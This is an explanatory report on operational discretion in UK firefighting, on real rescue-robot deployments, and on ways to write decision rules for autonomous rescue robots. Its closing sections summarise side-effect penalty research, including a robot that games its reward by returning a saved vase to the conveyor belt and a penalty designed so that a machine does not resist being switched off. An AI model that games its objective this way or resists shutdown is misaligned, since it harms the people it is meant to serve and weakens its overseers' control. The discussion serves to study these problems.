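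Butler and colleagues attribute this paradox to stress. Laboratory studies have found that people under acute stress deliberate less and rely more on rules and habits, and the incidents that justify discretion are likely to be the most stressful ones. Blood samples gave this explanation some support. After the sinkhole, but not after the fire, the commanders' white blood cells responded less strongly to a chemical challenge, which is a sign of recent stress. The commanders' own ratings were less clear, differing between the two incidents at only one of four checks, by half a point on a ten-point scale.

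This evidence doesn't show that stress caused the choices. Butler and colleagues don't report whether the commanders with the strongest stress reactions were the ones who followed procedure. They accept that the incidents might have affected stress and discretion separately, but think the pattern would then have no obvious explanation.

Another possible explanation is that commanders judged departing from procedure to be more dangerous at the sinkhole than at the flat fire. At the sinkhole, it meant sending a colleague into a hole with no sure way of getting out, whereas at the flat fire it meant taking a shortcut in familiar work, as experienced people often do.

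The guidance also allowed commanders to use discretion but didn't require it, so a commander who waited for the rope team at the sinkhole broke no rule. The experiment didn't establish whether waiting would have led to a child's death. The results from the flat fire are harder to excuse, since more than half of the commanders omitted a protection for their own crew without a reason the guidance recognised.

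Butler and colleagues recommend training commanders to cope with stress. All 27 UK fire services in an earlier survey taught decision-making, but only 14 taught any personal resilience and only nine included practical exercises in it. If stress makes commanders depart too readily from familiar procedures, a robot wouldn't share the problem. But if they do so because the shortcut usually works, a robot trained on their decisions could learn the same habit.

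### What replaced operational discretion

On 22 October 2025, an NFCC committee approved removing every reference to operational discretion from the national guidance on incident command. A matching change removed the term from NFCC's guidance for control rooms.

NFCC's announcements give no reasons for the change, which commanders had known for months was coming. In June 2025, Kasey Grainger, a station manager and command instructor in Cumbria, invited commanders to be interviewed about why it was happening and what it might help or hinder (*An Exploration of Operational Discretion at Fire Service Incidents*, 2025). Even someone who taught the subject therefore regarded the reasons as a question for research. The results of the sinkhole experiment would support removing a permission that commanders seldom used as intended, but NFCC has not cited them.

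Commanders can still depart from procedure by using "professional judgment", which NFCC defines as a combination of personal skills and qualities, knowledge and experience. NFCC allows this, including when explicitly following a procedure "may have a negative outcome".

On paper, this is a wider permission than the old one. It doesn't require the incident to be rare or unforeseeable, limit departures to a list of outcomes, or require the commander to return to procedure as soon as possible. Almost any procedure may have a negative outcome for somebody. The second commander at Galston, who knew that letting the paramedic go down was against policy, would have had an easier case to make under this wording.

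The change could still make commanders more cautious. An officer who feared prosecution could once have pointed to a named doctrine and shown that the case met its conditions, but now has to defend a personal judgement. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger, and the answer will depend on how services train and discipline their commanders. Commanders' decision logs should still cover decisions to take no action, such as the most important order at Galston, which was to wait.

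### Firefighters who depart from their instructions

Under the old doctrine, operational discretion belonged to commanders. Its rationale was that because a commander could authorise an unorthodox rescue, a crew member who intervened alone would probably put colleagues or the public at additional serious risk. The 2017 Grenfell Tower fire showed how difficult it is for a crew to keep to its instructions. Commanders sent crews up to find people in particular flats, and some met other residents on the way who needed help.

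It is hard to imagine a decent firefighter stepping past someone who is choking on the stairs. But stopping can lead to deaths in the flat the crew was sent to. The people there may have been told that help is coming, and the commander may not send anyone else because a crew is supposedly on its way. If the crew radios that it has stopped, the commander can send others to the flat, though at Grenfell radios worked poorly inside the building.

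The inquiry asked NFCC only to consider whether and when to discourage such departures, and to provide training for them; it didn't recommend a ban. NFCC responded in April 2026 with guidance that added poor decisions by people outside the command team to its list of hazards, along with a measure to control them. The announcement describes intense moral and time pressure, and says these firefighters need to be able to make decisions with incomplete information. NFCC evidently expects them to keep making some decisions themselves.

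### Tight rules or more freedom

Firefighters act on what they expect other crews to do. A crew fighting a fire in a flat may go further in because it believes a second crew is protecting the way out. If a commander drops the second crew without telling the first, the first may be taking a risk it would have refused. Fire Engineering's *Filing a Flight Plan* makes a similar argument about crews who rush in before anyone has taken command. Nobody knows where they are or what they are doing, so if they get into trouble, it isn't clear who should receive their distress call.

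Rules can also protect people from unfair blame. A service can consult specialists and study many incidents before it writes a procedure, whereas a commander may have two minutes and a poor photograph of the building. If a reasonable procedure leads to a death, it seems fairer to hold the service responsible than the officer who followed it. A rule also makes it easier for officers to refuse a dangerous request from a desperate relative or an eager crew.

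At Galston, however, the same protection gave commanders a reason to put the rule ahead of the casualty. The people who wrote the memos had time to think, but they didn't know what the firefighters at the shaft knew, that a woman was lying in cold water while the approved team drove in from several towns. NWCG's *Bias for Action*, from the group that coordinates wildland firefighting in the United States, argues that a leader who waits for complete information will almost always decide too late. Hesitation can also expose firefighters to greater risk for longer.

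NWCG expects leaders who depart from procedure to act within their superiors' intent, work in unison with others, and inform superiors as soon as it is safe to do so. It distinguishes this from freelancing, the fire service's word for acting outside the command structure. These requirements answer much of the argument about coordination, because colleagues can adjust to a departure they know about. They don't help when the departure is a mistake, and the flat fire experiment suggests that experienced officers make quite a few mistakes.

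A reasonable service would therefore be strictest about a rule when other people's safety depends on it at that moment, as the second crew's did at the flat fire. It could allow more freedom when waiting harms the casualty and the people taking the extra risk understand and have agreed to it. The volunteers at Galston met that description fairly well, although a collapse could also have killed Dunn and Hume below them.

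### Recognising the exception

An exception clause makes a rule safer only if someone can tell when the exception applies. Saving a life is the purpose of nearly every rescue, so a robot that took literally the clause "follow the procedure unless departing from it would save a life" could ignore its procedures most of the time. The old doctrine limited exceptions mostly through words like "exceptional" and "barrier", but deciding whether those words apply takes the same judgement that the designers hoped to avoid.

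Exceptions are also rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. In an invented example, robots attend 1,000 incidents, and following the procedure would be disastrous at ten of them. If their software recognises nine of those ten but also wrongly flags an exception at 5% of the other 990, the robots will depart from procedure about 59 times, and around 50 of those departures will be mistakes. A stricter setting might recognise only six of the ten and raise false alarms at 1% of the rest. The robots would then depart wrongly about ten times, but would follow the procedure to a disaster four times instead of once. To choose between the settings, a fire service would need to know how much harm a wrong departure does, and for many procedures nobody has measured it.

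Some exceptions can become checkable rules. The Galston memos could have included a rule that commanders wait for the outside team only if it could begin the rescue within, say, an hour. At 04:31, the fire service logged that the police team would arrive by 05:10, so a commander or robot checking the limit then would have decided to wait. The team was not complete until 05:50, and nobody from it entered the shaft until 06:21. The rule would therefore have to count the time until the rescue starts, not until a vehicle arrives, and commanders or robots would have to check the limit again whenever the estimate slipped. Someone would also have to justify the one-hour limit, because an hour might be too long for a person lying in water.

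A robot should also have less freedom than a crew because a faulty test in its software could cause the same mistake in every robot that uses it, while an officer who misreads an exception affects only one incident. For most exceptions it can't measure, a robot should follow the rule and immediately tell a person what it could do, which rule prevents it, and how long the alternative would take. It should repeat the message as conditions change, because the answer at 02:30 may be wrong by 04:00.

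Asking a person is not a complete solution either. At Galston, the firefighters had a plan and the equipment to try it. The decision went to a person with the authority to let them, but he applied the memo and refused.

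## What rescue robots have done, and who made the decisions

Rescue services have used robots at disasters since 2001, nearly always with a person driving. The engineer Robin Murphy took part in the first deployment, and by 2016 she had counted 49 later disasters, across 17 countries, where robots were used (Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, 2016). Most of the machines helped people see or reach further, while people decided whether to go in, what to break and when to stop. Of the few exceptions, the most useful to a designer come from places where robots lose contact with their drivers.

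### Four disasters

| Disaster | What the robots did | Who drove | Result | Who chose where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Looked into eight voids | Robot researchers | Several sets of remains, no survivors, loss of one robot | Officers on the rubble, later federal task forces |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Filmed, measured radiation, sampled dust | Operators at the plant | Readings from inside the reactor buildings, loss of one robot | The plant's owner |
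| Mexico City, 2017 | Looked into two voids in one building | University researchers | No survivors | Red Cross workers |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Looked inside collapsed buildings at several sites | A university researcher | No survivors, but help in ruling sites out | Rescue teams, working with the researchers |

The first robots reached the World Trade Center within hours of the attack on 11 September 2001. Steel beams had fallen into a dense pile, and many of the gaps in it were hot enough to melt a search camera. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, reports that the robots went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, compared with about two metres for a camera on a pole. In the eleven days when there was still hope of survivors, teams took robots out eight times but used them only four times. A robot's visit to a gap lasted less than seven minutes on average.

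At the World Trade Center in 2001, an officer in charge of part of the rubble would at first direct the robot team to a void. After 13 September, federal task forces requested the robots and chose the model and the operator. They turned down one robot that could move better in larger voids because it was obviously still a prototype. It is less clear who first asked for the robots. Platt, in *THE USE OF ROBOTS AS A SEARCH TOOL*, writes that New York's emergency management office requested them directly, but Murphy disputes Platt's account of the days before Platt's team arrived.

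Deciding to send in a robot also meant putting its operator in danger, because the operator had to crawl over rubble and walk along beams to reach the void. The team therefore waited until officers judged the area safe for people, and often had to leave again before getting there.

People also decided what to do when a robot was at risk. One robot went down from street level into a boiler room, and its cable caught on steel bars on the way back. The void looked promising, so rescuers shored it up, went in themselves and collected the robot on the way. In another case, a crane operator uncovered three tunnels, and the crews had 20 minutes before the cranes had to start again. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting permission would have taken longer than that, so the team sent its fastest robot and lost it.

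Most worryingly, people missed human remains that a robot's camera had recorded. One picture from inside a hollow beam contained three sets of remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Several task force members watched the video repeatedly and identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others when they reviewed the tape later. Tired people can miss such things, so a designer shouldn't assume that a human check will catch every mistake made by detection software.

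At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in March 2011, robots spared people exposure to radiation. Guizzo reports in *Videos of PackBot Robots Inside Fukushima Reactors Released* that the plant's owner, TEPCO, sent two American PackBots into three reactor buildings. Quince, a Japanese robot, later took dust samples and measured radiation on the fifth floor of the Reactor 2 building. According to *Japan's Robots*, Quince's operators then lost contact with it when a cable snapped, and they never used that unit again.

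According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Quince operator's screen showed seven camera views, including one of the radiation meter and one of the winder for the robot's cable. The operator also had to watch the robot's tilt, its direction and how much cable it had let out. One person had to monitor all of this before even considering whether the mission was still worth the risk of losing the robot.

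Outsiders know less about how people made these decisions. An operator who used the initials S.H. wrote about the work almost daily, but the posts disappeared in 2011 after they attracted attention. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reproduces some of them from a saved copy. Japan had developed robots for nuclear emergencies after an accident in 1999, but they didn't work in 2011. The major lessons in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* are about organisation and operation rather than any one machine.

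After an earthquake in September 2017, a team from Carnegie Mellon University took a snake robot to collapsed buildings in Mexico City. Red Cross workers watched it move for a couple of minutes and immediately identified places to use it. The workers needed it only once in three days, its operators told IEEE Spectrum (2017). Dogs and microphones were the main search tools, because smell and sound travel through concrete much better than light.

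Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues (2018) report in *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* that the snake robot provided a view of two voids that ordinary search cameras couldn't reach, and that they confirmed an open area was unoccupied. Camera images are good evidence about an open area but would be much weaker evidence about the space behind the next slab. The rescuers' biggest request was for a microphone and a speaker.

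The same university sent snake robots to La Guaira in Venezuela after the earthquakes of 24 June 2026. The team worked there from 30 June to 3 July, after the usual 72-hour rescue window had passed. Darwin Mick controlled the robot by cable, using a controller like a video game's, while rescuers and civilians watched the pictures it sent back. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes changing conditions and equipment failures, which meant Mick had to repair the robot as well as drive it.

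The team found no survivors, but it helped crews rule out some places and move on, and it reassured relatives. In *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026), the team's leader, Howie Choset, recalls sitting outside a building with a woman who didn't know whether her husband was alive. It would be terrible for someone in her position to be told mistakenly that nobody was there. Carnegie Mellon University's account doesn't mention anyone digging out the spaces afterwards to check, so we can't tell from it how often the robot's pictures led to the right conclusion.

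None of these robots found a living person, so the deployments provide no evidence about how a robot would behave with a casualty. They don't show whether it would pull too hard, misunderstand a refusal or treat an unconscious woman as dead. No robot injured a survivor at any of the four disasters, but that is not evidence that robots can handle survivors safely.

### Drivers' mistakes

Murphy, who has spent much of her career studying how people use rescue robots, says in the interview *how robots are changing disaster response and recovery* that she looked back over 34 disasters and found 13 failures that ended a robot's mission. She attributes about 51% of them to human error, and adds that on closer analysis the error was the designer's. Six failures out of 13 would be 46% and seven would be 54%, so the 51% must be approximate or come from a different count. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal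 Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy puts the share at over half.

Driving a small robot through rubble takes so much attention that operators can miss victims. Before 2001, one of Murphy's students documented operators driving past a victim who was directly in front of the robot. In later experiments, two responders sharing one robot were "nine times better" at finding a victim than one responder alone.

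The ninefold figure can't mean that pairs found nine times as many victims unless lone operators found almost nobody, because an operator who found 20% of victims alone could do at most five times better with help. The figure may refer to odds, in which case someone with an even chance of finding the victim alone would have a 90% chance with a partner. Either way, the advantage is large. A partner doesn't have to steer, and can ask about an unclear shape in the video. NSF, the US science funding agency, quotes Murphy as saying that people and machines can collaborate only when everyone sees the same live pictures.

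At the World Trade Center, the second person also handled the cable. On an average run, that person pulled the cable about eight times to keep it from tangling and helped the robot over or down something about nine times. An engineer who replaced the driver with software would also need another way to make these small corrections, which no operating manual lists.

If software did the steering, both people could be free to look, so some autonomy might help people make better decisions. The evidence from drones is less encouraging. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined the logs of 34 missions flown after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022 and found 51 human errors, spread across 31 of the missions. Twenty missions included autonomous flight and 17 included manual flight, with three using both.

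| | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in setting up or controlling the drone | 4 | 12 |
| Errors in following procedures | 22 | 13 |
| All errors | 26 | 25 |

When software flew the drones, pilots made fewer control errors but more errors in procedures, such as labelling the data so that someone could use it. The difference may come from the tasks, because squads used autonomous flight mostly for mapping. One squad also surveyed an area without being asked, which firefighters would call freelancing.

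Four missions failed outright. In three of them, the autonomous flight software had a bug and produced no usable data. Murphy and her co-authors count these as human errors because the squads could have flown again with different software. That classification is reasonable for improving training, but a buyer comparing autonomous and manual flight should count the three failures against the software, since labeling them "human error" can make it look more reliable than it is.

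Responders may want to keep driving robots themselves even when the software works. Murphy concluded in 2004 that full autonomy was unrealistic and undesirable for the near future, partly because rescuers didn't trust it. By 2016 she thought responders preferred a live view for almost every task, since disasters always contain surprises and people want to change the plan when they notice something. Her technical objections are now old, but better software wouldn't remove responders' wish to look again at something odd.

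### Robots at fires

The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) became interested in robots because of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame. According to FireRescue1, Paris firefighters used Colossus, a 500 kg tracked robot, when commanders decided to withdraw people from the blaze. Los Angeles's fire chief, Ralph Terrazas, asked a colleague to find out about it. The department put its own robot, the Thermite RS3, into service in October 2020. According to LAFD (2020), a firefighter drives it by remote control using its video, and it can deliver 2,500 gallons of water a minute.

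LAFD's *hourslong fire suppression effort saves neighboring businesses* (2022) describes a typical case. A party equipment warehouse was burning so fiercely that crews fought the fire from outside. The roof eventually collapsed, and the department then sent in the robot. At another fire, in the city centre, Assistant Chief Melford Beard switched to a defensive operation after crews had fought the blaze for over forty minutes. Three hours into the incident, LAFD used the robot on the remaining pockets of fire, in places unsafe for firefighters.

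In both cases the commander had already decided that the building wasn't worth a firefighter's life, and the robot let him do more after that decision. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the department most values its robots because it can pull crews out of conditions they might not survive and still fight the fire. In Power Systems Design's *Taking a Survey of Firefighting Robotics*, Terrazas makes the same point, saying that he could accept losing a machine but "cannot afford to lose a firefighter".

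The published cases provide only limited support for this. Crews had already left both buildings, so without the robot the fires would probably have burned longer without killing a firefighter. The robot would improve safety later, if somebody would otherwise have to go in to put out the last flames. To measure that benefit, the department would have to compare how often its crews entered damaged buildings before and after it bought the robot.

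People sometimes have to make a scene safe for a robot before it can enter. In November 2023, a fire in a storage yard under a Los Angeles freeway kept the Thermite RS3 robot out of the underpass. Its manufacturer, Howe & Howe, reports in *Thermite® RS3 Assists Interior Fire Fight on Los Angeles Freeway* (2023) that firefighters worked with hand-held hoses for several hours before the robot could go in. The robot then dealt with flare-ups that could have endangered the excavator crews who followed.

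The robot's driver also has to decide how much water to use. At full flow the robot delivers about 9.5 tonnes a minute, and some of that water stays in the building. The Nigerian commander who chose a smaller hose because he had seen cracks in the walls would have wanted to reduce the flow. Similar robots can also clear debris or open a way through a wall, and TheBigRedGuide notes that firefighters control their movements. The machines that Los Angeles describes using at these fires also have a person at the controls, although a Scientific American article is titled *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*.

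Russian forces in Ukraine sometimes strike the same place again after rescuers arrive, and burned-out cars may block the way to a building where people are trapped. Kyiv's emergency service has a team that operates robots, including one that lifts vehicles. The team's head, Inna Kovtun, learned to drive them in Austria and Germany. She told UNITED24 Media, in *5 Robots Helping Ukrainian Rescuers Save Lives After Russian Attacks*, that robots are a support tool and will never be able to replace people. Her experience is good evidence of what human-driven robots do well now, but much weaker evidence that robots will never replace people.

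Other users also call the robots tools. The Red Cross workers in Mexico City saw the snake robot as "just another tool". In *Firefighting Robots*, Baker (2026) describes machines that spray water, clear debris and work in hazardous places as a new tool in the firefighter's toolbox. People hold the user of a tool responsible for what it does. A service that sent out a robot without a driver would have to name somebody else as responsible for the robot's actions.

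Murphy argues in CRASAR's *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015) that refusing to use these tools is a moral failure. After Japan's 2011 tsunami, marine robots helped reopen a fishing port in four hours, when divers would have needed two weeks. Drones provided data about a mudslide in Washington State in seven hours instead of two to four days. These are strong arguments for using robots to collect information while people make the decisions, but they don't automatically justify letting a robot decide whom to dig out first.

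### Machines in the way

The best evidence of machines obstructing rescuers comes from machines that weren't part of the rescue. In January 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi drove towards the hoses at a fire in San Francisco, and firefighters couldn't stop it until they smashed a front window. A licensed driver would have known not to enter the scene. The taxi's software was making an ordinary routing decision, which had serious consequences only because of the fire. Responders elsewhere now deal with driverless cars often enough that the University of California, Berkeley has begun surveying them about it, according to FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026).

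During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a man lost sight of a drone he was flying to look at the flames. It hit a firefighting aircraft and made a hole in the wing, which put the aircraft out of service for several days. A person decided to fly that drone, but a drone flying itself could cause the same kind of collision if its software had no information about the aircraft.

Even trained squads have nearly had drones collide. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, two squads mapping neighbouring areas chose regions that overlapped, and their drones arrived in the overlap at the same time and height. Each plan was reasonable on its own, but together they put the drones at risk of colliding. Someone in one squad happened to be looking up and saw the other drone, and the squad prevented a collision by changing its own drone's altitude and abandoning its mission.

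A small ground robot that breaks down can block a passage, as one might have done in the access tunnel at Pike River. Large robots are more dangerous. CRASAR warns that using them to move rubble risks causing a second collapse that kills survivors. A robot's extra strength could therefore be the main hazard in a pile of rubble.

A robot that fails safely can still disrupt the work. During the 2018 Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, a drone on an automatic survey hovered and took no pictures. The pilot eventually found that the software still held a height limit from a flight on the mainland. The limit was a checkable rule and the drone obeyed it safely, but it was the wrong limit for the volcano. The pilot could solve the problem because the drone was still in contact.

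### When the signal fails

The fast robot that Murphy's colleagues sent into the tunnels in 2001 used a radio link. The signal came and went for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds, then failed completely seven minutes into the run, when the robot was on its way back and probably within about 12 metres of the entrance. The team tried to pull it out by its safety rope, but the rope broke.

Steel and concrete block radio signals, and conditions can change during a mission. USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, gives the example of a ceiling that collapses between robots in a burning building. Robots that tolerate more heat will face this problem more often, because they could still be working in a room after the way out is blocked. *Fire-suited robot dog withstood 1,832 Fahrenheit blaze in tests* (Tyson, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that operated for ten minutes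 at about 1,000°C while its battery stayed below about 43°C.

When a robot loses contact with its operator, nobody can tell it whether to stop, continue or return. If it stops, it may block the only way in. If it continues, it may disturb rubble that a person would have left alone. If it returns, it may leave behind someone it has just found. The designers have to choose one of these as the default before the mission.

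Going back to the last place with a signal is often sensible, but the robot has to know where that was. The robot lost in 2001 could measure how far its tracks had turned, but the rubble made those measurements useless. A cable solves part of the problem, but it can tangle, and it can snap, as Quince's did. It also limits how far the robot can go and how many corners it can turn.

Asking a person takes time even when the robot can find its way. Suppose the robot is 60 metres beyond the last place with a signal and moves at 0.3 metres a second. It needs 200 seconds to drive back and another 200 to return, and a person needs a minute to answer, so each question takes 460 seconds. In an hour-long search, one question would leave about 52 minutes for searching, and seven would leave about six. The robot therefore has to settle most questions itself or do very little work, and a designer who promises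 that "a person will decide" needs to explain how the question will reach that person.

DARPA tested how well robots could work on their own in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021. In the final, held in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, teams had an hour to find 40 objects in tunnels, caves and imitation city spaces. The objects included heated mannequins that represented survivors and things a lost person might leave behind, such as a backpack or a phone. A team scored a point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots, and rock blocked much of the radio signal.

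The robots built maps, chose passages and left small radio relays along the way. When they went out of range, they kept exploring and came back later with what they had found. The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, scored 23 points each, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. The competition showed that robots could search a big, unfamiliar underground space for long periods without anyone steering them, which was a large advance on the robots of 2001, which people drove.

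It also let software make choices that would matter morally in a real mine, where a robot that searches the left passage first leaves anyone in the right one waiting. Exploration software usually chooses the route that should reveal the most unmapped space for the distance travelled, which is efficient if nobody knows where the survivors are. A rescuer who heard a cough from the smaller passage would go there first, but a robot would continue to the larger one unless its software gave the cough some value.

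The competition left out the harder decisions, since nobody had to cut a beam, free a pinned arm or explain to a family why the search was over. The winners missed 17 of the 40 objects. Some may have been in passages that no robot reached, and a robot may have passed others without recognising them. A commander would need to know which had happened, because only the unvisited passages are an obvious place to search next. On the leading teams, the human supervisor usually checked the software's detections before reporting them, because each team could make only a limited number of reports.

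Software has since influenced the order of a real search. In July 2025, Italian mountain rescuers used it to examine about 2,600 drone photographs of Monviso, where the climber Nicola Ivaldo had disappeared the previous September. It flagged a small patch of red, which proved to be his helmet, and the rescuers recovered his body. People chose which slopes to photograph, the software selected a few of the pictures, and people then checked those. If the software had missed the helmet, the family would have waited longer, but the same error could be fatal in a search for someone injured the day before.

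Progress at collapsed buildings has been slower. After the Surfside collapse in 2021, Murphy asked in Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* why rescuers were no better off operationally than 20 years earlier. The robot in Venezuela five years later still had a cable and a human driver. This is weak evidence of what current software could do, because the team had 24 hours to pack, and batteries, transport and repairs caused trouble that better software wouldn't have fixed.

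The competition also made one decision easier than it would be in a rescue. A robot that found a mannequin beyond radio range could leave to report it. If the robot found a conscious person, leaving would bring help sooner, but the person would lose their only sign of rescue. Staying would provide some light and company, but nobody outside would know where to dig. A firefighter would explain why they had to leave and promise to come back. A robot could play the same promise through a speaker, but somebody would have to make sure that the crew kept it.

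## Writing the rules for a robot

A robot beyond radio range can follow only the rules it already has, so a fire service must decide what those rules allow before sending it in. The case of the person behind the partition is simple enough to work through with numbers.

Suppose a neighbour is trapped in the next room, under the same upper floor. The explosion that jammed the door also left a gap at the foot of the partition, just wide enough to pull an adult through. A crew would need 40 minutes to arrive, shore up the upper floor and bring the neighbour out.

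| Option | Time until the person is out | Person survives | Rescue causes a lasting injury | Floor falls and kills the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the crew | 40 minutes | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| Cut out one panel | 14 minutes | 85% | 5% | 4% |
| Drag the person through the gap | 4 minutes | 88% | 30% | 1% |

The following figures are invented, and a real robot would have only rough estimates. In 1,000 such cases, 310 people would die if the robot waited, 190 if it cut and 130 if it dragged. Dragging would also leave 300 people with a lasting injury, such as a damaged spine, compared with 50 for cutting.

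### Four ways to write the choice down

The simplest specification adds everything into one score. Suppose the designers award 1,000 points if the person survives, subtract 1,000 if the neighbour dies, and subtract *w* points for a lasting injury. On average, cutting scores 810 − 0.05*w* and dragging scores 870 − 0.3*w*, so the robot drags if *w* is below 240 and cuts if it is above. By choosing *w*, the designers decide whether a lasting injury is more or less than about a quarter as bad as a death, even if they only meant to pick a round number. The estimates are also too rough for this arithmetic. At *w* = 200, dragging scores ten points more, which is equivalent to one percentage point of survival, and nobody can estimate survival that finely in a damaged flat.

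A strict priority order avoids the need for weights. The designers could tell the robot to maximise the person's chance of survival and to consider injury only if two options tie. Options almost never tie exactly, so the robot would drag the person even if dragging raised the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point and injured everyone. If the designers put "cause no injury" first instead, the robot would wait, and far more people would die.

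The best-known priority order is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. At the partition, both acting and waiting may lead to harm, so this law rules out all three options. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story in which Asimov introduced the laws. A robot circles a pool of fuel because its order to fetch the fuel conflicts with protecting itself. Under a strict ranking, the robot would have gone in, since obeying orders comes before self-preservation. It gets stuck because the laws in the story vary in strength, which makes them more like a weighted score.

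Engineers can also limit the probability of each harm and let the robot choose the best option within those limits. Suppose the limits are 10% for injury and 3% for a collapse. The robot then waits, because dragging exceeds the injury limit and cutting, with an estimated 4% risk of collapse, exceeds the collapse limit. In 1,000 such cases, 120 more people die than if the robot had cut. Engineers also need to specify what each limit covers. If the 3% applies to each cut separately, five cuts at the limit carry a 14% chance of bringing down the floor. If the limits also cover harm from waiting, the robot may have no permitted option.

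The fourth form consists of rules about what the robot must, may and must not do, with exceptions. Logicians call the study of such rules deontic logic, the logic of obligation. For the partition, the rules could include these:

- The robot must not cut before a crew has shored the floor, unless the person will probably die before then and someone has confirmed that the panel carries no load.
- The robot must not pull a person before checking that their limbs are free, unless fire or water will reach them first.
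- If the robot has cut without shoring, it must not cut again until a person has checked the floor.

Designers who write a plain list of prohibitions can easily forget rules like the last one, which applies only after the robot has cut without shoring. An investigator could also trace which rule led to which action, which is much harder with a score. But the robot can't see whether the panel carries a load, so the exception doesn't apply and the robot waits. If the designers add a general exception for anyone about to die, the rules allow the robot to either cut or drag but don't specify which. The designers also still have to set a probability limit to define "will probably die".

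*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) presents a way to check a robot's plans against a store of safety knowledge that experts have audited. The paper acknowledges that one error or omission in that store could still lead to a catastrophic failure.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which a machine must always respect, from transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside. A ban on cutting when gas levels exceed a limit is an invariant goal, and bringing the person out is a transient one. A usable specification would probably combine both kinds, because a robot with only invariant goals could satisfy them all by never moving.

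A firefighter would probably first ask whether the person can move their legs, a step that all four specifications also leave out. If the person can, the risk of injury from dragging might fall from 30% to 5%. Dragging would then be at least as good as cutting on every measure in the table, and the disagreement about *w* would no longer matter. A specification should therefore let the robot spend a few seconds improving its estimates before it chooses.

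### Penalties for side effects

The table has no column for the gas pipe. The general penalty on change, mentioned at the start, was meant to cover harms that designers forget. Most proposals for one, from 2016 onwards, have this form:

*score = task reward − β × d*

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and *β* is the weight on that change.

Choosing a baseline is difficult. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that if the baseline is the world as the robot found it, the robot will resist changes that other people make. A rescue robot might then obstruct the crew clearing rubble. If the baseline is a world where the robot does nothing, designers have to define "nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box or holding up a slab isn't being passive.

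Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured change by what it makes impossible:

*d = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)*

*N* is the number of possible states of the world. *R₀(s)* is how easily the robot could reach state *s* from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R₁(s)* is how easily it can reach *s* now. For example, a robot should walk round a vase, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on all irreversible change would forbid the omelette, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward is large enough.

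Cutting the panel is like breaking the eggs, but the formula treats the panel and the timber beside it alike. Suppose the world consists of a panel, a timber and a gas pipe, each either whole or broken, and the robot can't repair anything. Cutting the panel makes four of the eight possible states unreachable, so *d* is 0.5. Cutting only the timber also gives 0.5. Cutting both gives 0.75, so the second cut adds only 0.25.

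Designers who forgot the floor above might leave the neighbour out of the score. With these values, waiting would then score 700 and cutting the panel would score 850 − 0.5*β*. If smashing the timber as well would free the person sooner and raise their chance of survival to 93%, it would score 930 − 0.75*β*. The robot breaks both the panel and the timber if *β* is below about 307, and waits if *β* is above that. No value of *β* makes it cut only the panel, which is what the designers wanted.

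Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warned in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that designers often start with a high weight on the penalty and lower it until the machine behaves well, but they can go straight from a machine that does nothing to one that does damage. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others. That would work at the partition if the timber counted for more, but somebody would then have to value each part of the building, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

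Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. They give the machine a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

*penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|*

*Qᵢ* is how well the machine could do at extra goal *i* from then on. The extra goals can even be random. In small test grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had listed.

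The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses, partly so that a machine has no incentive to avoid being switched off. A rescue robot would therefore incur a penalty for clearing a blocked staircase as well as for blocking one. In the same grid worlds, the machine never reached its goal when the weight on the penalty was above 1.

Penalising a robot for differences from a world in which it did nothing can also backfire in a rescue. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. A rescue robot with the same specification could carry a person out of a flat and then return them to it.

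Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. But as Lindner and colleagues explain, this comparison also removes the incentive to clean up. A robot that opens a door is penalized once for everything the open door might cause, and gains nothing by closing it again, even in a burning building where a closed door may keep someone alive.

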